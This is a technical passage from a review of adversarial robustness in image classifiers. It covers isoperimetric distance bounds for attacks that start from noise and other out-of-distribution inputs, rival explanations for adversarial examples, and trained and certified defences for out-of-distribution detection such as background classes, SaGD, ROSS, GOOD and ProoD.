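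For noise, a theorem gives a distance without any assumption about the network's shape. Suppose an image *x* comes from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every value, and the network assigns a share μ of such images to class *T*. Let *E* be the set of all inputs assigned to *T*. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

$$P\big[\text{dist}(x,E)\le t\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{t}{\sigma}\right),$$

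where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Setting the right-hand side to one half shows that the median L2 distance to the class is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The noise that Sehwag and colleagues used had a standard deviation of 50 out of 255, or 0.196. If a classifier assigns 1% of noise images to a class, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, and the median distance from a noise image to that class is at most 0.196 × 2.33 ≈ 0.46. A typical noise image is 0.196 × √3072 ≈ 10.9 from plain grey, about 24 times as far. In 3,072 dimensions, even a class that contains a small share of the noise images is close to most of the others.

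Ford and colleagues used this inequality for photographs with added noise. Gaussian noise with a mean of 127 is a mid-grey picture with added noise, so the same argument applies to it. Ford's team tested five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models by making 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and using PGD to find the nearest error to each copy. The median distances were close to the maximum that the inequality allows for the models' error rates on the noisy copies.

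The distances are longest when the class is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The L2 distance to such a boundary can be converted to an L∞ distance, as in the earlier linear example. If the boundary's 3,072 weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, the L∞ distance is about 0.0226 times the L2 distance.

| Share of noise images in the class | Median L2 distance, at most | Median L∞ distance, flat boundary |
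|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 2.6/255 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.73 | 4.2/255 |
| 1 in a million | 0.93 | 5.4/255 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.18 | 6.8/255 |

Even a class that almost never appears on raw noise may therefore lie within the usual bound of 8/255 of most noise images.

The middle column depends on few assumptions. The noise must be Gaussian, which is only approximately true, since about 1% of the values would fall outside the range from 0 to 255. The nearest point in the class might also have values outside that range. The bound applies to the median image, not every image, and it guarantees that a nearby point exists but not that PGD will find it. The last column depends on the much stronger assumptions that the boundary is flat and the weights are spread over all the pixels. If all the weight were on 30 pixel values, as in the earlier linear example, the L∞ distance for a class with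 1% of the noise would be about 21/255.

### The least-likely class

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network seems at first to contradict the table. At a bound of 8/255, attacks from noise reached the least-likely class only 6% or 7% of the time. If that class held one noise image in a billion, 86% of attacks would succeed against a flat boundary with random weights. For only 7% to succeed, the class would have to hold about six noise images in a billion billion.

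That is very small, but the same boundary also predicts nearly complete success at 16/255 and none at 1/255, as Sehwag and colleagues measured. Much of this agreement does not depend on how the weights are spread. With a flat boundary, the scores of noise images follow a bell curve, and each extra step of attack shifts the whole curve towards the target class. A success rate of 6% at 8 steps puts the middle of the curve about 1.5 standard deviations short of the boundary. Success in all of 1,000 attempts at 16 steps puts it at least 2.7 beyond. Eight steps therefore shift the curve by at least 4.3 standard deviations, so the middle of the curve for unaltered noise lies at least 5.8 short of the boundary. At that distance, at most about three in a billion noise images fall in the target class.

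This estimate assumes that the same class is least likely for nearly every noise image and that PGD finds the best change. Neither published rate confirms these assumptions, and a curved boundary could produce the same jump. The low success at 8/255 is still consistent with the isoperimetric inequality, which guarantees a short distance only to a class that already contains a noticeable share of the noise images, and the least-likely class apparently contained almost none.

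### Rival explanations

Several researchers had used concentration arguments before Ford and colleagues. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studied an artificial dataset of points on spheres, where the only way to make adversarial examples rarer is to make fewer ordinary errors. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that this carries over directly to real images, which is that adversarial training had made networks more robust without reducing their test error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that these theories require a classifier that makes some errors and classes whose examples follow a concentrated distribution, such as a Gaussian. It is unclear whether photographs satisfy the second condition, but Gaussian noise does by construction, so the argument is strongest when the starting point is noise.

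Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up. The changes add up from any starting point, which explains why undefended networks fail on test images, logos and noise alike. Salvatore and colleagues object that linearity does not explain why attacks with many steps beat attacks with one. Their objection shows that networks are not exactly linear, but Ford and colleagues still found distances close to those of a linear model. Linearity also fits the results for defended networks if adversarial training weakens the response to small changes mainly near the training images. This is plausible, but the attack rates alone do not establish it.

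Another theory holds that networks rely on faint patterns that predict the class but people cannot see. Adversarial training would teach a network to ignore these patterns. A network that ignores a pattern in a cat picture should also ignore it in a logo, so some resistance should reach every input. This theory explains the partial protection of unrelated photographs better than it explains the remaining gap. Salvatore and colleagues argue that it also fails to explain why the confident regions of robust networks have fewer dimensions. The objection is reasonable, because ignoring a pattern leaves it free to vary, which should if anything add a dimension. However, their dimension estimates also depend on how far each search travelled from noise, so the evidence against the theory is weak.

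A third account is that networks behave well on the thin surface, or manifold, of natural images and badly off it. If so, noise should be the easiest starting point for an attack, as it was for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. But Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have also found adversarial examples on the manifold.

The paper's theory treats dimension as the cause. Across its 18 networks, robustness, fewer dimensions and longer distances from noise were correlated, but adversarial training could have caused all three.

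Of these explanations, near-linearity has the best support as the reason successful attacks generally lie close to their starting points. The training objective explains why nothing requires those distances to be larger for inputs far from the training data. Neither explanation predicts how well a model will resist attacks that start from a particular logo.

### The digits that resist

Handwritten digits are the clearest exception. The training objective gives no reason to expect resistance around them, yet the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks starting from digits better than those starting from its own test images.

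The digits' black backgrounds may contribute to the resistance, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. An attacker can brighten a black pixel but cannot darken it, so roughly half of the useful changes are unavailable there. For a nearly linear network, this would at worst halve the effect of the attack, so digits at a bound of 16 should be about as easy to attack as photographs at a bound of 8. However, attacks succeeded for only 12% of the digits at 16, compared with 45% to 55% of the photographs at 8.

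Starting confidence does not fully explain the differences in resistance either. The network's mean confidence was 0.81 on unaltered digits, higher than on photographs or noise, and the digits were also harder to attack. But its mean confidence was 0.93 on test images, which were easier to attack than the digits.

The isoperimetric inequality gives no prediction for digits, because they do not follow a Gaussian distribution. They occupy a tiny, highly regular part of image space, and a class could easily be absent from that part and everything near it. If the same digits were redrawn in grey on a lighter grey background, the attacker could make every pixel lighter or darker. Attacking these images would show how much of the digits' resistance comes from black pixels and how much from their shapes.

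## Can training or certification push successful attacks further away?

Ordinary adversarial training leaves most OOD inputs exposed because its objective covers only the training images and their immediate surroundings. A researcher can change this by adding OOD images to the objective. The ball of radius ε that limits an attack then becomes a training target, because the network has to reject every point inside it, or at least give every point low confidence:

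$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{out}}(\theta,z+\delta)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss on a labelled image *x*. In the second term, *z* is an OOD image, and *L*out is high when the network confidently assigns *z* + δ to one of its classes. κ sets the balance between the two terms. The OOD images don't need class labels, because *z* belongs to none of the classes and, if ε is small, neither does any image within ε of it.

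### A background class

Sehwag and colleagues tried this in 2019 by giving their CIFAR-10 network an extra class, *b*, for images that belong to none of the ten. They trained it with the loss

$$\alpha\,\tilde{\ell}(x_{\text{in}},y)+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde{\ell}(x_{\text{OOD}},b),$$

where ℓ̃ combines the loss on an image with the loss on an attacked version of it, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of image. The network thus learns to label attacked cats "cat" and attacked mushrooms *b*. An attack on a mushroom now succeeds only if it escapes the background class and also reaches its target.

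The experiments used 5,000 images from an OOD collection, the same number as CIFAR-10 has for each class. One experiment used 5,000 images from each of four collections and gave each collection its own background class. The table shows the percentage of attacks with random targets that succeeded, first at a bound of 8 and then at 16, on the 0 to 255 scale.

| OOD images used in training | From ImageNet | From VOC12 | From internet photographs | From Gaussian noise |
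|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 / 83.8 | 54.9 / 91.0 | 46.3 / 83.9 | 88.6 / 100 |
| ImageNet | 7.4 / 39.1 | 36.3 / 84.8 | 34.7 / 77.2 | 0 / 5.4 |
| VOC12 | 15.8 / 54.5 | 32.2 / 80.7 | 33.1 / 75.5 | 24.0 / 100 |
| Internet photographs | 39.1 / 81.0 | 54.5 / 90.8 | 0.9 / 38.5 | 42.3 / 100 |
| Handwritten digits | 42.9 / 82.9 | 51.2 / 90.4 | 45.4 / 82.3 | 72.2 / 100 |
| All four | 8.6 / 49.0 | 31.6 / 80.2 | 1.3 / 43.7 | 0 / 51.4 |

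Training on 5,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million images cut the success rate of attacks that started from other ImageNet photographs. At a bound of 8, the bound used in training, the rate fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. At 16 it fell from 83.8% to 39.1%, so many attacks still succeeded at twice the training bound. Before this training, half of the attacks succeeded within a distance of about 9, by the linear estimate used earlier. Afterwards, that distance was more than 16.

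Training protected much less predictably against attacks from other starting points. After training on VOC12, attacks from noise succeeded 24% of the time at a bound of 8 and 100% at 16. Training on a collection of internet photographs almost eliminated successful attacks from that collection at 8 but barely affected attacks from VOC12, which also consists of photographs. The network may have learned to recognise something peculiar to the collection rather than unfamiliar photographs in general.

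Extra training can even make some attacks succeed closer to their starting points. Attacks from noise reached the least-likely class 24% of the time at a bound of 8 after the network was trained on internet photographs, compared with 6% before. The network trained on ImageNet alone did better against attacks from ImageNet than the one trained on all four collections, and far better against attacks from noise at a bound of 16, although Sehwag and colleagues write that combining all four gave the best results.

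The method reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by at most 1% with one OOD collection and 3.1% with all four. Attacks that started from CIFAR-10 test images succeeded about as often as before. Sehwag and colleagues regard resistance to *all* OOD inputs as the main unsolved problem.

### Lowering confidence around outliers

Other researchers kept the original classes and trained the network to be unsure about outliers, the OOD images used in training. Alongside their proof about overconfidence, Hein and colleagues proposed ACET, which searches the ball around a noise image for the point where confidence is highest and trains the network to lower its confidence there. In 2020, *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* trained on attacked outliers and attacked familiar images together. A 2021 method from the same group, ATOM, selected the outliers most useful for training.

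ACET and ATOM are meant to resist only changes to OOD inputs. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) also covers attacks on in-distribution images. If an attack lowers the scores of real CIFAR-10 images, a detector that must accept 95% of them has to lower its threshold, which lets more OOD images through. The paper's method, ATD, trains a discriminator on attacked images of both kinds.

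Better attacks soon undid some of this progress. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained ACET and ATOM with their original code and attacked them at an L∞ bound of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random OOD image (50% for guessing). With SVHN house numbers as the OOD images, the attack lowered ATOM's AUC from 94.4% to 24.1% and ACET's from 99.3% to 4.6%, so an altered house number usually scored higher than a real CIFAR-10 image.

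These networks are hard to test because training makes their output nearly flat around OOD images, where the gradient can be exactly zero. Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several versions of PGD with an attack that needs no gradients, and started from varied points inside the ball, including a lower-contrast version of the image. For each image they kept the worst result. They also attacked the original ACET and ATOM networks, which did even worse.

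### Sharpness-aware geometric defence

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, describe SaGD, a method that needs no outliers. It trains on familiar images altered with Jitter, an attack that rescales the logits and adds random noise while computing its loss. The network maps each image onto both a sphere and a hyperbolic space, and learns to keep images of the same class together in each. Because adversarial training tends to produce a jagged loss that is hard to minimise, the training also favours weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. To score a new image, the detector measures the distance from its features to those of a nearby training image.

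Li and colleagues tested SaGD on six OOD datasets and altered both the familiar and the OOD images by up to 8/255. The table gives average miss rates for CIFAR-10 networks, with thresholds that accept 95% of the familiar images. FGSM takes one gradient step, PGD takes ten, and the CW attack minimises a different loss.

| Attack | ATOM | ATD | SaGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
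| FGSM | 55.1% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| PGD | 66.1% | 57.0% | 28.7% |
| CW | 73.2% | 56.8% | 22.3% |
| AutoAttack | – | 48.0% | 32.2% |

On CIFAR-10, averaged over the unaltered images and five attacks, SaGD missed 27.7% of OOD images and ATD missed 42.6%. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 49.9% and 67.6%. Training on attacked images accounts for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Without it, SaGD's average miss rate rose to 73.4%, whereas removing the step that smooths the loss raised it only to 32.4%.

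These results probably overstate the distance to the nearest successful attacks. A single FGSM step did more damage to SaGD than ten steps of PGD or AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. On CIFAR-100, four of the five attacks lowered SaGD's miss rate, so they worked less well than leaving the images unaltered. This suggests that the attacks were mainly aimed at changing the classifier's answer and had little success in finding images with good detection scores. An attack aimed directly at SaGD's distance score, run for many more steps, would be a much better test.

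Even under these attacks, the protection was limited. When Li and colleagues doubled the PGD bound to 16/255, the miss rate doubled. When they trained with PGD instead of Jitter, the network missed 20.3% of OOD images under FGSM but more than 86% under each of the other four attacks and on unaltered images. Resistance to one attack therefore did not imply resistance to another at the same distance.

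### Synergistic smoothing

A method from 2026 tries to protect a trained network without changing it. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* introduces ROSS, which makes 25 noisy copies of an input and computes an existing detection score for each copy. It takes the median score, *m*, and measures how much the scores vary with their median absolute deviation, *s*. Let *t* be the median score that 95% of familiar images exceed. The final score is

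$$S=\min(t,m)+\max(0,\,m-t)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{s}\right).$$

With λ = 0.05, *t* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.8, an image whose scores vary by *s* = 0.05 gets 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1. A more stable image, with *s* = 0.01, gets 0.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.3. An image with a median below *t* gets no bonus, because some OOD images have very stable but low scores.

At a detection threshold of exactly *t*, the bonus can't change any decision, since *S* reaches *t* only when *m* does. The bonus can still improve the AUC, or the miss rate if the threshold on test images differs from *t*. On unaltered images, it lowered the miss rate for one score on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 45.8%, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. The median therefore probably provides much of the protection at the usual threshold.

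The main attack ran PGD for 40 steps to raise the scores of OOD images. On CIFAR-10, ROSS improved Liu and Qin's boundary score as follows:

| Attack bound | Boundary score alone: missed | With ROSS: missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.0% | 51.1% |
| 4/255 | 96.0% | 60.5% |
| 8/255 | 99.6% | 82.0% |

For many images, ROSS clearly pushed successful attacks further from their starting points, but most attacks still succeeded at the usual distance bound. We can't conclude from SaGD's much lower miss rates that it is the stronger defence, because the ROSS experiment attacked a detection score directly.

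More noise makes ROSS more resistant to attack but worse at ordinary detection. The paper measured this with GEN, a score based on how probability is spread over the classes. The figures are AUCs for CIFAR-10.

| Standard deviation of noise | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
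| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

At 0.1, the value the paper recommends, the AUC is 6.5 points lower than at 0.025, and the miss rate on unaltered OOD images rises from 32.2% to 45.8%. The paper calls the loss on unaltered images minimal, but many users would notice the extra misses. Computing time is less of a problem. It rose from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image, because a graphics processor can handle the 25 copies together.

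The main attack followed the gradient of the original score and ignored the smoothing. A second attack, at a bound of 4/255, averaged the gradient over noisy copies and did less damage. But it used only five copies, so the average was rough. An attack that averages over hundreds of copies might succeed nearer the starting points.

Median smoothing can also provide a certificate, but only a weak one at this noise level. Randomized smoothing theory implies that after a change of L2 size *d*, the new median must lie between the Φ(−*d*/σ) and Φ(*d*/σ) quantiles of the original noisy scores. With σ = 0.1 and *d* = 0.1, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles, a range that may be narrow enough to be useful. But an L∞ bound of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, more than 17 standard deviations, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

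### Certificates for a whole ball

Interval arithmetic can certify every point within an L∞ distance of an OOD image. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses it in a training method called GOOD. The calculation starts with the range of each pixel value. With a bound of 0.01, a value of 0.50 can lie anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51. If a unit in the first layer computes 3*a* − 2*b* from two such values, its output lies between 3 × 0.49 − 2 × 0.51 = 0.45 and 3 × 0.51 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.55. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives ranges for the logits.

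The resulting ranges are always valid but often too wide. If two units compute exactly the same thing and a later unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −0.10 to 0.10. This excess width builds up from layer to layer. Training with GOOD can reduce it, because GOOD minimises the calculated bound itself, which favours weights that make the bound tight.

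Let *u*ₖₗ be the calculated upper limit on how far the logit of class *k* can exceed that of class *l* anywhere in the ball, with *u*ₖₖ = 0. The confidence at every point in the ball is then at most

$$\max_k\;\frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

If no class's logit can exceed any of the other nine by more than 1, the confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + 9*e*⁻¹) ≈ 0.23. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a chimpanzee photograph for which a CIFAR-10 network's confidence stays below 22.7% throughout a ball of radius 0.01. An attacker might still make "truck" the leading class inside that ball, but the picture could not pass a detector that requires a confidence of 0.5. Any attack that beats both the classifier and the detector must therefore lie outside the ball.

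GOOD applies interval arithmetic to the classifier, which restricts it to fairly shallow networks. Meinke and colleagues avoided this restriction with a method called ProoD. They trained a small separate network to estimate *q*(*x*), the probability that an image is in-distribution, and combined it with an ordinary classifier:

$$p(y\mid x)=q(x)\,p_{\text{cls}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

Here *K* is the number of classes. If *q* is near zero, each class gets a probability close to 1/*K* whatever the classifier's answer. In the worst case an attacker drives the classifier's confidence all the way to 1, so the confidence in the ball is at most

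$$\frac{1}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}q(x+\delta).$$

With ten classes and a certified maximum of 0.2 for *q*, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Only the small network needs a certificate, so the classifier can have any design.

ProoD also corrects the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for images far from the training data. The last hidden layer of the small network outputs only values of zero or more, and Meinke and colleagues force all the weights after that layer to be negative. As an image moves outwards along a straight line, at least one of the layer's outputs normally grows without limit, so *q* falls towards zero and the confidence approaches 1/*K*.

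### Certified distances and attack distances

A certified radius is useful only if the detector can separate familiar images from the OOD images within that radius. The guaranteed AUC measures this separation by replacing each OOD image's score with the highest score that the certificate allows. GOOD₈₀ and GOOD₁₀₀ are versions of GOOD that apply the worst-case loss to 80% and 100% of the outliers. All radii are L∞ distances.

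| Network and training data | Radius | OOD images | Accuracy | AUC, unaltered | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₁₀₀, MNIST | 0.3 | Grey CIFAR-10 images | 98.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| GOOD₁₀₀, SVHN | 0.03 (7.7/255) | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| GOOD₈₀, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 (2.6/255) | CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| GOOD₁₀₀, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.2% |
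| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | SVHN | 95.0% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | SVHN | 77.2% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| ProoD, nine animal groups from ImageNet | 0.01 | Aircraft | 97.3% | 99.8% | 67.4% |

For digits and house numbers, the certified radius matches or nearly matches the usual attack bound, and the guarantee is strong. For CIFAR-10, the radius is less than a third of the usual 8/255, and even at that radius the guaranteed AUC is close to that of random guessing. This is still better than an ordinary network, whose guaranteed AUC is zero. Meinke and colleagues report that some guarantee remains at 8/255.

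A detector can have an AUC above 50% and still miss most attacks. Meinke and colleagues found that neither ProoD nor any other method of the time could prove a useful limit on the miss rate when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUC certificates establish only that the worst altered images tend to score slightly lower than real ones.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* concluded that certified defences could not compete with adversarially trained ones at a bound of 8/255. That comparison favours adversarial training partly because an attack can fail to find successful examples within the bound, whereas a certificate accounts for all of them. At a bound of 0.01, ProoD's guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-10 was higher than the attacked AUC of ACET and ATOM for three of four OOD collections. On CIFAR-100, ATOM did better under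 attack, with AUCs of 50% to 81%, but its accuracy was 9 percentage points lower than ProoD's.

ProoD's AUC under attack was never more than 1.4 points above its guaranteed AUC, so a stronger attack within the same distance bound could lower it by at most 1.4 points. GOOD's guarantees were looser. In tests by Meinke and colleagues, a retrained GOOD₈₀ had an AUC of 76.8% under attack on SVHN but a guaranteed AUC of only 43.4%, and its true worst case could lie anywhere between the two.

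### Costs for familiar images and ordinary detection

Certifying low confidence around OOD images lowers accuracy much less than certifying the correct class around familiar ones. GOOD₈₀ classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare this with 71.2% for a network trained with interval arithmetic to resist changes of 2/255 to CIFAR-10 images. But the design that GOOD requires is less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18, which reached 95.0%. ProoD closes this gap by leaving the classifier uncertified.

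How much this training worsens ordinary detection depends heavily on the outliers used. GOOD's outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which includes pictures of cats, trucks and the other CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained to have low confidence at every point near such pictures also becomes less confident on real CIFAR-10 images. This is probably why GOOD₁₀₀ had an AUC of only 70.0% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, compared with 84.3% for the ordinarily trained network. GOOD₈₀ leaves the most difficult fifth of the outliers in each batch out of the worst-case loss, which raised the AUC to 85.6% but weakened the guarantee.

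ProoD has a similar trade-off, controlled by a single number that raises or lowers *q* for all images. On its own, the small network had an AUC of 72.6% on unaltered house numbers and a guaranteed AUC of 65.6%. When Meinke and colleagues combined it with the classifier and raised *q*, the AUC on unaltered house numbers rose to 98.3% and the guaranteed AUC fell to 53.3%.

Adversarial training without outliers can also harm detection of unaltered OOD images, as Song and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. *One Model, Many Behaviors* suggests the same for ImageNet. Among its networks that were no more accurate than the standard network (76.2%), the less accurate ones tended to detect unaltered OOD images less well, and most of these were adversarially trained.

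### Other radii, norms and outliers

Protection usually continues some way past the training radius and then weakens. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that GOOD's guarantees held up surprisingly well at radii larger than those used in training. But protection can also end abruptly. In the background-class results, the success rate of attacks starting from noise rose from 0% at a bound of 8 to 51.4% at a bound of 16 for the network trained on all four collections.

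An L∞ certificate carries over poorly to other norms. A certificate at 0.01 covers changes with an L2 distance of up to 0.55 if they are spread evenly over all 3,072 values, but only 0.01 if they fall on a single value. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who repaints a few pixels or slightly rotates a logo. Meinke and colleagues note that ProoD's general structure would work for other kinds of change, but that certification would need a method other than interval arithmetic.

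Guarantees can extend to kinds of image that were absent from the training data. GOOD₁₀₀ trained on CIFAR-10 and natural outliers had a guaranteed AUC of 99.0% on uniform noise, so noise can be among the easiest inputs to protect. The MNIST version was not trained on letters as such, yet it separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0%. Its guaranteed AUC for letters altered by up to 0.3 was only 3.3%.

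Some of that failure may be unavoidable. A handwritten "l" can already look exactly like a 1, and a change of 0.3 may be enough to turn some other letters into legible digits. A network that classifies digits correctly should be confident on these images, so no valid certificate could rule out high confidence on them.
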